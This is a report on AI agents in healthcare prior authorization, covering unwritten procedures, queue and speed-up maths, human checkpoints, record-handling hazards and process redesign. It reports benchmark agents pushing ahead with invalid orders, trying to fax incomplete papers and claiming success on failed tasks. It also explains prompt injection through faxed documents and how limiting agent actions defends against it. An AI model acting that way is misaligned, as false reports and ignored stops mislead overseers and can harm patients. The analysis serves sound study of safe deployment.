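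An agent could also learn on the job by noting what went wrong and using those notes in later cases. This might eventually work best, because the agent could update its notes as things change, but it has the weakest evidence so far. Agents on χ-Bench did far worse when they worked through all the cases in one session, so experience alone doesn't make them better. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents should try small actions to discover what triggers a hidden rule. A hospital could allow that on a test copy of its EHR, but could hardly allow it on real patients' records, and a clinic can't make a test copy of a payer's portal.

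No single method is enough. Koppel and colleagues concluded the same about their five sources, each of which would have found only some of the workarounds. A sensible approach would be to draft the procedure from logs and recordings, then pay experienced staff to correct it. Correcting a draft is easier than recalling the whole procedure from memory, and a clerk who sees the general helpline number in the draft will probably correct it.

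### Why a new employee learns the job

One objection is that none of this is specific to AI. A new clerk doesn't know which number to call either, yet most new clerks become useful within weeks. If people can learn these procedures that quickly, agents should be able to as well.

The objection is partly right. Much unwritten knowledge is simple, and people do pass it on. Alter cites a hospital study in which interns handed a list of workarounds to the next group, and an agent could read such a list. But none of these studies measured how long newcomers take to learn this knowledge, and some newcomers don't catch up. Koppel and colleagues found that some workarounds arose because nurses didn't know the hospital's drug policies, and linked this problem to high turnover, agency staff and transfers between units.

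New employees learn largely from being near their colleagues. They can ask the person at the next desk, and they overhear the answers to other people's questions. They also find out about their mistakes, because the people affected complain. If a clerk sets off a hidden workflow that makes an employee's laptop disappear, the employee will phone the clerk, who will remember the call. An agent may never hear of the complaint, and if its harness doesn't save notes, it will start the next case knowing no more than before.

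Some of this is already changing. A clinic can give an agent an account on the staff chat system, where it can ask questions and save the answers for later cases. The clinic can also send complaints back to the agent, or to whoever maintains its instructions. Agents then have an advantage over people, because a lesson that one copy learns can reach all the others at once and isn't lost when somebody retires. A wrong lesson would spread just as fast, so someone should check the saved answers. These improvements depend at least as much on the clinic as on the model, since staff have to answer the agent's questions and tell it when it is wrong.

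Authority and goodwill are harder to give an agent. Suchman's clerk could offer the supplier a trade because her supervisor had approved it and the supplier had reason to believe her. A clinic could authorise an agent to make such offers within limits, but the supplier or payer would still decide whether to accept them from a machine.

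## Waiting, exceptions and human approval

An AI agent that knew every unwritten rule in a clinic would still have to wait for other people. Someone at the payer has to read the request, the physiotherapist's office has to resend a missing page, and a doctor may have to approve the agent's draft. These steps take little work, but they can account for nearly all the time between the order and the decision.

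### Why a fast agent may barely shorten the process

If an agent affects a share *p* of the elapsed time and makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The agent leaves the share 1 − *p* unchanged, so the whole process can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), even if the agent works instantly.

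Suppose a prior authorization takes ten days (240 hours), of which two hours, or 0.8%, are staff work. An agent that did this work ten times as fast would save 1.8 hours, and the request would still take about nine days and 22 hours.

The agent would help more if it also shortened the waiting. If the request spends four of its ten days inside the clinic, mostly in somebody's in-tray, an agent that starts on each item within minutes could shorten any part of those four days.

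| What the agent speeds up | *p* | *s* | Speed-up | New duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff work only | 0.8% | 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 days |
| All work and waiting inside the clinic | 40% | 20 | 1.6 | 6.2 days |
| Everything except one day's wait for a doctor's approval | 90% | 20 | 6.9 | 1.5 days |

In the last row, the approval might take the doctor two minutes. It costs a day because the doctor is busy with patients.

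Most real requests are faster than this invented one. MedCity News (2026) reports KFF's finding that insurers' median response time for standard requests was about one day in 2025. The mean can be much higher than the median. In the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025*, the median was 1.0 days and the mean 3.1, so the slower half of requests must have averaged at least 5.2 days. Wisconsin measures from when the request arrives, which leaves out the clinic's preparation. The work itself takes much less time than the wait. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* cites an estimate of 12 to 13 hours a week for about 39 requests, or roughly 20 minutes each.

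An agent can also prevent waiting elsewhere. Humana, a large insurer, promised that from January 2026 it would decide at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day. The promise doesn't cover faxed or incomplete requests. An agent that noticed the missing physiotherapy page before submitting could, in a few seconds, prevent days of waiting at the insurer. This makes *p* hard to estimate in advance, because *p* should include every delay that the agent avoids.

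Elapsed time is also only one measure of the benefit. In the first row of the table, the patient gains almost nothing, but the clinic saves nearly two hours of staff time per request, which may be reason enough to use the agent.

### The exception queue

Suppose a payer receives 1,000 requests a day and its agent completes 85% of them. The other 150 are exceptions, and each takes a person 12 minutes. That adds up to 30 staff hours a day, or six hours each for five people.

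Exceptions tend to be harder than routine cases, so the agent's share of cases overstates the labour it saves. If staff used to spend three minutes on each routine request, the 850 routine requests took them 42.5 hours a day, out of 72.5 hours for all requests. The agent would handle 85% of the requests but save only 59% of the work.

How long an exception waits depends on how close the staff are to full capacity. In the simplest queue model, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in days, is

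1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are in cases per day. A team that can handle 160 exceptions and receives 150 takes 0.1 day on average, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. A team that can handle only 151 takes a full day. The two teams differ by nine cases, which is less than two hours of work.

The delay rises so steeply because exceptions don't arrive evenly. If 170 arrive one Monday, the first team ends the day ten behind and catches up on Tuesday. The second team ends 19 behind and can reduce that backlog by only one a day, so it needs 19 ordinary days to catch up.

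The formula assumes random arrivals and very variable handling times, treats the whole team as one fast worker, and leaves out overtime. Actual delays will therefore differ, but any team working close to its limit will struggle to clear a backlog.

A slightly better agent can greatly shorten delays for such a team. If the exception rate fell from 15% to 14%, the second team would receive 140 cases a day and its average delay would drop from one day to 0.09 days. But the gain is easy to lose. Agents make requests easier to send, so clinics may send more. At the old exception rate, a 7% increase in requests would use up all the first team's spare capacity. Once arrivals reach capacity, the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing. A manager might also respond to the better agent by cutting staff until the team has as little spare capacity as before.

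### Why uninterrupted steps are worth more

In practice, steps that need a person often come between the agent's steps and reduce their value. The calculations so far have left this out by treating the agent's steps as one block. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this effect.

In the model, a company must complete every step of a process in a fixed order. Either a person does a step by hand, or the AI attempts it and a person checks the result. If the attempt fails, the AI tries again. When one round of prompting and checking takes time *t* and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes *t*/*q* of a person's time on average.

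The AI can also do several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. The person checks only the last step, so the expected checking time is that step's *t* divided by the product of the success probabilities of all the steps in the chain. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt.

Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's chance of success |
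|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. If the AI does all three in a chain, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI completes the whole chain only about one time in four, but four quick checks cost less than doing the first step by hand once. The AI is therefore assigned the second step, even though a person does that step at a lower cost.

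The order of the steps also affects the cost. In another example, two of four steps are fairly easy for the AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, using no AI gives the lowest cost, 28. If the two easy steps are adjacent, the AI can do both with one check, and the cost falls to about 24.

An analogue step can break a chain in the same way. If the agent can't phone the payer, it has to stop while a person makes the call, types up the answer and restarts the agent. A clinic that no longer needs the call may therefore save more time than the call itself took.

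However, the figure of 15.6 is too optimistic for prior authorization. It is based on the assumptions that a failed attempt does no harm and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. But a clinic can't always take back a wrong request, and on χ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on largely the same cases each time, so repeating a failed case would often have been useless. The broader point about interruptions depends less on these assumptions, because every extra check or handover takes up somebody's time.

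Demirer and colleagues compared the model with a US database of occupations, whose tasks a language model had put in order, and with a collection of business processes that practitioners had documented in order. In both, the steps people used AI for were next to each other more often than they would be by chance. But the chains were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. The data on AI use comes from a 2025 study, so chains may well be longer now.

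In the occupational data, AI was about four to six percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after, after the researchers adjusted for differences between types of work. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to AI were more scattered, but the occupational data showed no clear pattern of this kind. As Demirer and colleagues emphasise, these are all associations, so they don't prove that scattered steps cause companies to use less AI.

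### How far deployed agents work alone

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve, correct or complete the agent's work. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed survey of how often agents in use reach one. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot.

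Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said that their agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. For comparison, a person needs 21 steps on average to complete a χ-Bench task, although the two studies may not count steps the same way.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had given their agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own. One of the 16 agents helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. A second model scores the agent's answers, and experts see the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.

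Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Some interviewed teams pointed out that an agent that needs five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. That fits the speed-up formula, since making the agent faster would hardly change how long the whole process takes.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own networks and looked for successful deployments, so the sample isn't representative. The models in the study are also at least a year old.

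In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own usage data to measure how long Claude Code, its agent for programmers, works after an instruction before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

New users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

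Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. Claude classified 73% of them as having a human involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible. Human involvement was more common for the simplest tasks (87%) than for the most complex (67%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where it is usually easy to test the result and undo a mistake. Both are harder for a clinic that has already sent a request.

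The approval rates are already out of date. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company decided in August that, on most plans, an automated check would replace approval of each action. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

### Published results from hospitals and payers

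Few hospitals or payers publish how many cases their systems complete without a person. NYU Langone's colonoscopy pipeline, which used robotic process automation instead of an AI agent, updated the record for 27% of outside reports.

On the payer side, Optum sells a tool that extracts clinical information from doctors' records and compares it with the rules for approval. HIT Consultant (2026) reports an early result of 56% less review time. This figure comes from the vendor and measures reviewers' time, not how long patients waited. The tool can approve requests by itself, but most payers using it have started with a person making every decision, according to Becker's (*Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*).

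Hospitals and payers are also testing automation together. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes a trial at Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital system, that uses AI inside the EHR to automate most of the prior authorization request process.

Far more records exist for WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed prior authorization for 13 services to be sure that Medicare will pay, and private companies use AI to review the requests. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the records, found that they missed this target for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. EFF is a critic of the programme, but Medicare's own letters support the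 complaint. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare confronted four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs and missing paperwork.

The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer, according to a report from the Office of Senator Cantwell. The report says that approval had previously taken one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones. That comparison is doubtful, because Medicare had not required advance approval for most procedures before the pilot, and the earlier times match the pilot's targets. The total time from request to procedure is a better indication. In Washington state, it rose from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*.

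Judging by the records, these delays had other causes besides human review. A month before the launch, one contractor warned that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Other delays arose between organisations. RISE's *New report* describes authorization numbers that Medicare's payment contractors wouldn't accept, tracking numbers that arrived days late, and long waits on the phone.

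Patients also had to do some of the extra work. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who spent ten hours on the road for one back injection because he learned only on his first trip that he needed approval. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, but he hasn't gone.

### Why the checkpoints exist

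At least five different causes can put a person into an agent's workflow, and each would need a different remedy.

| Cause | Example in a prior authorization | What could remove the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue step | The payer discusses a request only by phone | A digital channel, or an agent that can handle the call |
| Unreliable model | The agent submits a request with an expired document | A more reliable agent or a better automatic check |
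| Login or portal restriction | The portal sends a code to an employee's phone | An account or API meant for agents |
| Liability | The clinic wants a doctor to take responsibility for the request | A contract or law that settles who pays for mistakes |
| Legal requirement | A clinician must review every denial | A change in the rules |

Unreliability has the clearest evidence. Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Halt*, built a simulated payer portal and an EHR with 836 invented patients who needed genetic sequencing. The agents had full access and no phone calls to make. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%, but both almost always submitted flawed requests that they should have held back. A clinic would therefore want a checkpoint before submission even if every channel were digital. Better design may eventually make it unnecessary, since Gemini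 3 Pro identified 91% of the problems when it only had to review the records, without operating the browser.

Access restrictions are harder to measure. When Claude Code stopped by itself, 12% of the stops were because it lacked credentials or access, 11% were to get approval, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. These figures come from programmers, who can usually grant the access themselves. A clinic has to ask the payer, so missing access could account for a much higher share of stops there. *Prior authorization in the real world* (Hughes, 2026) discusses the 1 January deadline for payers' APIs. Some portal restrictions may matter less after that date, because a request sent through an API shouldn't need a code from somebody's phone.

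Legal requirements are easier to identify because they are written down. WISeR's rules require a clinician to review every denial. Optum follows the same principle in its product, and one of its executives told Becker's, "We do not and will not automate denials." Under such a rule, a payer that automated every approval would still need people to review at least 12 to 18% of requests, at the denial rates KFF found. The actual share would be higher, because the software would also refer doubtful requests that clinicians then approve.

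That minimum alone is unlikely to explain waits of several weeks. Two of the WISeR contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If a clinician had spent half an hour on each, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 20 clinicians working full-time. The half-hour is a guess, and the total leaves out requests that the clinicians approved. Still, the contractors could presumably have hired that many people.

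Liability is the hardest cause to measure. When Pan and colleagues asked which type of challenge was the most serious, 38% of 29 respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability. Only one chose the category that includes who is responsible for an agent's decisions. These answers may understate the importance of liability, because the respondents build agents, and a hospital's lawyers might have answered differently. Many of the systems also already had a person making the final decision, which may be why liability seemed a minor problem.

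The causes also overlap. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that connecting to old systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had limited what their agent could do. Three of those five also had trouble with testing the agent or with mistakes on complex tasks. A single checkpoint can also serve several purposes. A clinician who reviews denials meets the legal requirement, takes responsibility for the decision and may catch the model's errors. Even if the model made no errors, the payer would still need the clinician for the first two reasons.

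Researchers disagree about what the short runs mean. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites the survey by Pan and colleagues and attributes the heavy oversight to models that aren't yet reliable enough. Pan and colleagues agree that reliability is the main problem, but think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice.

Anthropic found that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. This is some evidence that unreliable models aren't the only constraint on autonomy, since otherwise it should jump whenever a better model comes out. Growing trust and improvements to the product probably explain part of the increase, and Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Programmers, then, can drop some checkpoints without a better model.

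The surveys by Pan and colleagues and by Anthropic contain no comparable data on faxes, payer portals or denials. Neither survey recorded which of the five causes stopped each case in a single set of cases. A clinic could easily collect this information by having staff choose one or more reasons whenever the agent hands them a case. It could then see how many cases would still need a person if the model made no mistakes.

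## Safety hazards where digital and paper steps meet

Each handover between an AI agent and a person, a fax line or another organisation takes time and can lose or distort information that a patient's treatment depends on. Hospitals had this problem long before they had agents. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) analysed 2,522 reports of medication errors from six sites. About half (1,308) involved the software doctors use to enter orders, and one of the most frequent faults was that an order never reached the right place. These figures don't support going back to paper, because the software actively contributed to only 171 of the 1,308 errors. It didn't cause the other 1,137, but a better system might have caught them.

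### Messages that never arrive

A sender usually knows that a message has left, but often doesn't know whether anybody has read it. A fax confirmation shows only that another machine received the pages. Sekanina, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Interprofessional collaboration in the home care setting*, held group discussions with 17 German home care nurses. Faxing mostly worked, but some nurses couldn't tell whether their messages had reached the doctor, so they sent reminders. One nurse, who gave the example of an inflamed feeding-tube site, complained of having to chase a problem five times before anyone dealt with it. Following up added work, but the nurses at least knew that they might have to ask again.

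In October 2020, a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a new electronic health record system in which doctors chose the destination of each order from a menu. Some choices matched no real destination, and the software sent those orders to a queue that the hospital didn't know about. Doctors got no warning, and the orders looked complete to them. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's inspector general, found that more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue by June 2021. VA reviewers identified 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up psychiatric appointment and later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself.

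VA's deputy secretary objected that about 77% of the orders were for scans and weren't really unfilled. The inspector general replied that staff still had to deal with every one. Even if the deputy secretary is right, fewer orders were lost but the number of patients harmed is the same.

VA's older record system would have prevented this, because it didn't let a doctor sign an order with an invalid destination. The supplier added a warning to the new system in February 2022, but orders kept going missing. In June, a VA official said the queue held an average of 28 orders, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

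An agent could have made the same mistake as the doctors, since it would have seen the same signs of success. HealthAdminBench can't show whether agents would follow up because, as Chen and colleagues note, it treats each portal submission as final and has no recipient to reply.

A message can also reach an organisation and sit there unprocessed. In three regions of England, NHS Shared Business Services, a company partly owned by the government, had to redirect medical letters that had gone to the wrong family doctor. They included test results, changes to medication and child protection notes. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in its *Investigation* (2017) that the company inherited 8,146 unprocessed items in 2011 and had about 205,000 by January 2014. The final count was 709,000. None of the contracts set a performance target for this work, and staff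 regarded it as "just filing". An administrator emailed managers about the backlog three times in the summer of 2015, but the company didn't inform NHS England, its customer, until March 2016.

The company valued the redirection service at £193,000 a year. Dealing with the backlog cost at least £6.6 million in administration, or more than 30 years of that income.

From June 2015, NHS England required doctors to return misdirected letters to the sender instead of forwarding them. Some kept forwarding them to the old offices, which a new contractor, Capita, was taking over. Capita's contract didn't require it to redirect letters, and it eventually put them in storage. An AI agent that strictly followed the contract would have done the same. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into clinical correspondence handling in the NHS* (2018) reports a second backlog of about 373,000 items.

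The best safeguard is to confirm that a message has had its intended effect. If an agent faxes a missing page to a payer on Monday, it should check on Tuesday whether the payer's portal lists the request as complete and, if not, alert a named staff member. Agents are well suited to this follow-up because they do it reliably.

The institution also needs an alert for when the usual documents stop arriving. A faulty network cable once stopped a London hospital's emergency department from sending summaries to family doctors, according to North East London ICB's *BHRUT*, a notice from the local NHS. The hospital then set up an alert for its IT staff. A receiving clinic could set up a similar alert for when a hospital that normally sends ten summaries a day sends none.

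Too many reminders also cause problems. VA staff sometimes asked outside doctors for the same records several times because they couldn't see which ones were already waiting in a backlog. Thousands of agents could send duplicate requests much faster. Each reminder should therefore include the original request's reference number so that the recipient can recognise a duplicate.

### Tasks marked complete too early

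VA pays outside doctors to treat many veterans, and the doctors must send back their notes within 30 days. If the notes don't come, VA policy is for staff to close the referral anyway once they have confirmed the visit, and to request the notes three times within 90 days. VA OIG's *Facilities Faced Challenges Retrieving Medical Records from Community Providers* (2025) examined nearly 3 million closed referrals for appointments between October 2023 and April 2024. Staff had closed nearly 1 million of them under this policy. Some of the notes arrived later, but in December 2024, at least eight months after the appointments, about half a million closed referrals still had no notes attached.

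The opposite error was also common. For about 630,000 referrals, the notes were in the EHR but staff hadn't marked them as received. An agent that relied on the status fields might therefore tell a doctor that a referral was finished when the results were missing, or ask for notes that VA already had.

Some staff broke the 90-day rule by leaving referrals open so that somebody would follow them up. This is one of the safer kinds of workaround because it kept the record accurate and preserved a check. An agent instructed to enforce the rule would have closed all of those referrals.

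A clinic can reduce the problem by recording separately whether the patient attended, whether staff requested the notes and whether the notes are in the chart. The agent should also look for the document itself, as the inspector general's team did when it found that it couldn't rely on the status field. This check is particularly important for agents because those tested on AutomationBench usually reported success on tasks they had failed.

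### Documents in the wrong chart

When a test result goes into the wrong chart, one patient's doctor doesn't see it and another patient's doctor may act on it. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed in Adding Non-VA Medical Records to Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2021) checked how staff at seven facilities had filed outside mental health records for 209 veterans. It found 108 errors, affecting 92 veterans (44%). Some records were in another veteran's chart. Others were duplicates, had unclear titles or belonged to a different referral, so the share of veterans affected by dangerous errors must be lower than 44%.

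Software can make such mistakes more likely. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) studied a 750-bed American hospital where doctors ordered drugs by computer. They interviewed and observed staff, surveyed 261 junior doctors and identified 22 ways the system made errors more likely. Of the junior doctors, 55% had found it hard to tell which patient they were ordering for, and 23% had this trouble at least a few times a week. The system listed patients alphabetically, which put similar names together, and didn't show the patient's name on every screen.

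A missing name could also mislead a computer-use agent, especially if its harness keeps only the most recent screenshots. The agent should return to a screen that shows the patient's name and date of birth right before it saves anything.

To prevent misfiling, VA required staff to check every document they scanned, including whether they had chosen the right veteran. Staff at all seven facilities sometimes skipped this check. Software can do it every time, for example by reopening each filed document and comparing the name and date of birth on the page with those in the chart. This won't help if an earlier reading error changed the name, or if two patients share both details.

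Institutions should keep the paper original until someone has checked the scan. At seven of the eight VA facilities visited for an earlier audit, managers hadn't ensured that staff did the required quality reviews before shredding the paper, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA's paper health records digitization backlog is 5 miles high*.

### Paper and electronic records that disagree

At the hospital that Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied, specialists generally approved antibiotics for three days at a time. On the second day, a sticker went on the patient's paper chart to remind the doctor to ask for an extension. But doctors ordered drugs on the computer and often didn't see the sticker. Of the junior doctors surveyed, 83% had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotic treatment in the previous three months. Some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody knew whether a doctor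 had meant to stop the drug.

The electronic record could also be wrong about when patients received their drugs. Nurses said they recorded up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift, because recording each one at the time meant finding a free computer and working through several screens. Many doctors knew this, and found the nurse to ask when the timing mattered. An agent that read only the EHR would have no reason to doubt the recorded time.

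The study is more than 20 years old, and the system mostly used single-colour screens from before Windows, so hospitals have probably fixed many of the faults it found. But electronic records can still be incomplete. VA OIG's earlier audit report, *health information management medical documentation backlog*, estimated in 2019 that VA facilities had a 5.15-mile-high stack of paper and at least 597,000 electronic files that staff hadn't yet added to patients' records.

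An agent that finds no allergy in the chart should report that it found no record of one, not that the patient has no allergies. A hospital can help by deciding which record is authoritative for each kind of information and putting reminders in that record. It should also store the time a dose was given separately from the time the nurse entered it, so that an agent can at least see that an entry was late.

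### Agents that carry on when they should stop

In one HealthAdminBench task, an agent has to process an order for a feeding pump. The patient's chart contains the required record of a face-to-face evaluation, but the evaluation is more than six months old, so the order is invalid. The agent should stop and record why. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) reports that many AI systems continued with the order, and some tried to fax the incomplete papers. They could read the date but didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

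Handler doesn't say how many failed. Bedi and colleagues also list failure to halt among the main ways administrative automation goes wrong. An agent can have this weakness and still score well overall. The best agent did well on equipment orders, but most of those orders were valid, so an agent that always sent the documents could also do fairly well.

Agents in the *Hard to Halt* experiment had the same weakness. One of them could spot most of the problems when it only had to review the records, but when it also had to operate a browser, it either missed them or didn't act on them. This may be partly because developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks during training.

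An RPA robot is safer than an agent in one respect, because it stops if the data don't meet its rules. An agent's flexibility lets it handle an unfamiliar form, but also lets it work around an obstacle that was there for a reason.

It therefore makes sense to put the most important stops outside the agent. The fax software could refuse to send a feeding-pump order if the evaluation is more than six months old. This check only compares two dates, and the agent can't override it. For problems that are harder to express as rules, a second model could review the finished request before it goes out. The clinic should also count justified stops as successes when it measures the agent's performance, because counting only completed orders gives whoever maintains the agent a reason to make it stop less often.

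An agent can also stop too readily. Each unnecessary stop adds a case to the exception queue and may delay a patient whose order was valid.

### Documents that contain instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can't always tell them apart. If a fax contains a sentence worded as a command, the agent may carry it out as though it came from the clinic. Security researchers call this prompt injection when it is deliberate, and have demonstrated it many times with web pages and emails. Faxing gives little protection, because anyone who knows the number can send a fax and put any name on the cover sheet.

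The sender may also mean no harm. A hospital's letter might make an ordinary request, such as asking the family doctor to stop a patient's aspirin before an operation, but the doctor has to decide whether to follow it. An agent that can edit the medication list should pass the request to the doctor without changing the list.

The most reliable protection is to limit what the agent can do after it reads an outside document. In NYU Langone's colonoscopy pipeline, for example, which didn't use a language model, the reading software could pass only three values to the robot that changed the record. In a pipeline like that, a misleading sentence in a document could produce a wrong date, but it couldn't make the robot send records to a stranger.

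### How well people catch mistakes

A human check is the usual safeguard against all these hazards, but people are not very good at watching for rare errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process leaves the operator with an especially hard job. The operator must watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when it does, with less practice at the skills needed. A clerk who approves an agent's requests all day but no longer writes any is in a similar position.

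People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about 20% correctly and the most experienced slightly less than half. The effect on office work may be smaller, because checking a form for an expired date is easier than reading a scan, but a clerk with 200 forms to approve is unlikely to study each one as closely as a radiologist studies a scan.

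A better agent can make the reviewer's check less effective and still reduce the number of undetected mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of these errors, so 20 get through. A newer agent gets only ten wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just 20% of them, so eight get through. The clinic is better off than before, but it would have only four undetected errors if the reviewer still caught 60%.

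Adding another checker doesn't always help, because each may rely on the other. At the hospital that Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied, the system warned doctors about a drug allergy only after they had ordered the drug. Doctors said these late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. The pharmacists did review every order, rejecting about 4%, and their computer gave drug interaction warnings that the doctors' system lacked. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has no such advantage, so the clinic should also show them the original fax.

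A required sign-off can also leave documents unsent. Digital Health's *Newcastle Hospitals reviewing documents for unsent patient letters* (2023) reports that Newcastle's hospitals began reviewing 24,000 electronic documents in September 2023, after an inspection found that some letters might never have gone out. According to The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors' letters*, a second clinician had to sign off each letter that a colleague had drafted, and the letter stayed in a folder if the clinician didn't do this correctly. Newcastle Hospitals' *patient related documentation* states that the 24,000 included internal documents and accounted for less than 0.3% of patient contacts, so patients' doctors probably missed fewer than 24,000 letters. The folder should still have had an alarm. An agent that drafts letters faster than clinicians can approve them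 would fill such a folder much sooner.

Clinics can make human checks more effective by reserving them for steps that are hard to undo, such as submitting a request or changing a medication, so that reviewers have fewer items to read. For a few critical fields, the reviewer could enter the value from the original document before seeing the agent's answer. A clinic could also mix in test cases with known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. This takes some staff time, but without it the clinic has little idea whether the check works.

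### How much harm has occurred

The strongest evidence of harm comes from systems that didn't use AI agents. VA's reviewers linked 149 cases to the hidden queue after examining patients' records. The evidence from the two NHS backlogs is weaker because neither review was finished when its findings were reported. By May 2017, the review of the first backlog had found 1,788 cases of potential harm and no confirmed harm, but family doctors hadn't yet responded on 175,000 lower-priority items. The review of the second backlog had found no actual harm by early 2018.

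The difference may be partly due to what went missing. The VA lost orders, so some patients never got an appointment or treatment, whereas many of the NHS letters reported on care that had already taken place. It is also hard to prove years later that a patient would have been better off if a letter had arrived.

Most of the evidence on AI agents shows errors rather than harm. The agents that tried to fax expired documents were in a simulation with invented patients. Real patients did wait longer under WISeR, the Medicare pilot, but those delays had several causes.

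The remaining risks to patients are inferred from related evidence. Agents will probably misfile some documents, because they make mistakes on similar tasks and people misfile documents too. The expectation that someone will use a fax to manipulate a clinic's agent is based on attacks through other channels. This evidence does not show how often either problem will occur, or whether agents will do worse than the staff who made many of the mistakes described above.

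### Whether delays protect patients

One argument for keeping some analogue steps is that they give people time to notice mistakes. A clerk who retypes a list of medications may spot that a dose is ten times too high. A request that waits in a tray until the afternoon can still be withdrawn at noon, whereas an agent could send the same request within seconds, before anyone looks at it.

The argument is right about some steps, but a delay is useful only if somebody looks at the item while there is still time to change it. NHS SBS held letters for years without anyone noticing that a patient needed treatment. To protect patients' privacy, some of its staff had instructions to read only enough to find the correct address, so they had little chance of spotting anything urgent. In the pharmacy that Koppel, Metlay and colleagues described, the pharmacists' review protected patients, and the wait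 was a side effect of that review.

A deliberate pause can work much better. While NHS England was returning the second backlog to doctors, it sent out a package of child protection notes on three children without the practice's name in the address. The package went to a supermarket with the same postcode. NHS England immediately stopped the returns and passed the remaining letters to a specialist team. There were still letters to hold back because it had been sending out the 373,000 gradually.

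A clinic could build a similar pause into an agent's work. Staff might hold outgoing requests for an hour in a list they can all see, or limit a new agent to 20 submissions a day until somebody has checked the results. Urgent cases should skip the queue. An hour's delay would make little difference to most patients in a process that already takes days.

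## Redesigning processes around agents

A clinic that uses an AI agent in prior authorization can leave the rest of the process alone or change it to simplify the agent's task. Its four main options differ most in how many other organisations have to cooperate.

| Response | Main cost | Who must agree | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent use the old channel | Software, and staff for the cases it can't finish | Hardly anyone outside the clinic | Lost faxes and long waits remain |
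| Add an API | Building and maintaining the connection | Both organisations and their software suppliers | Some partners never connect |
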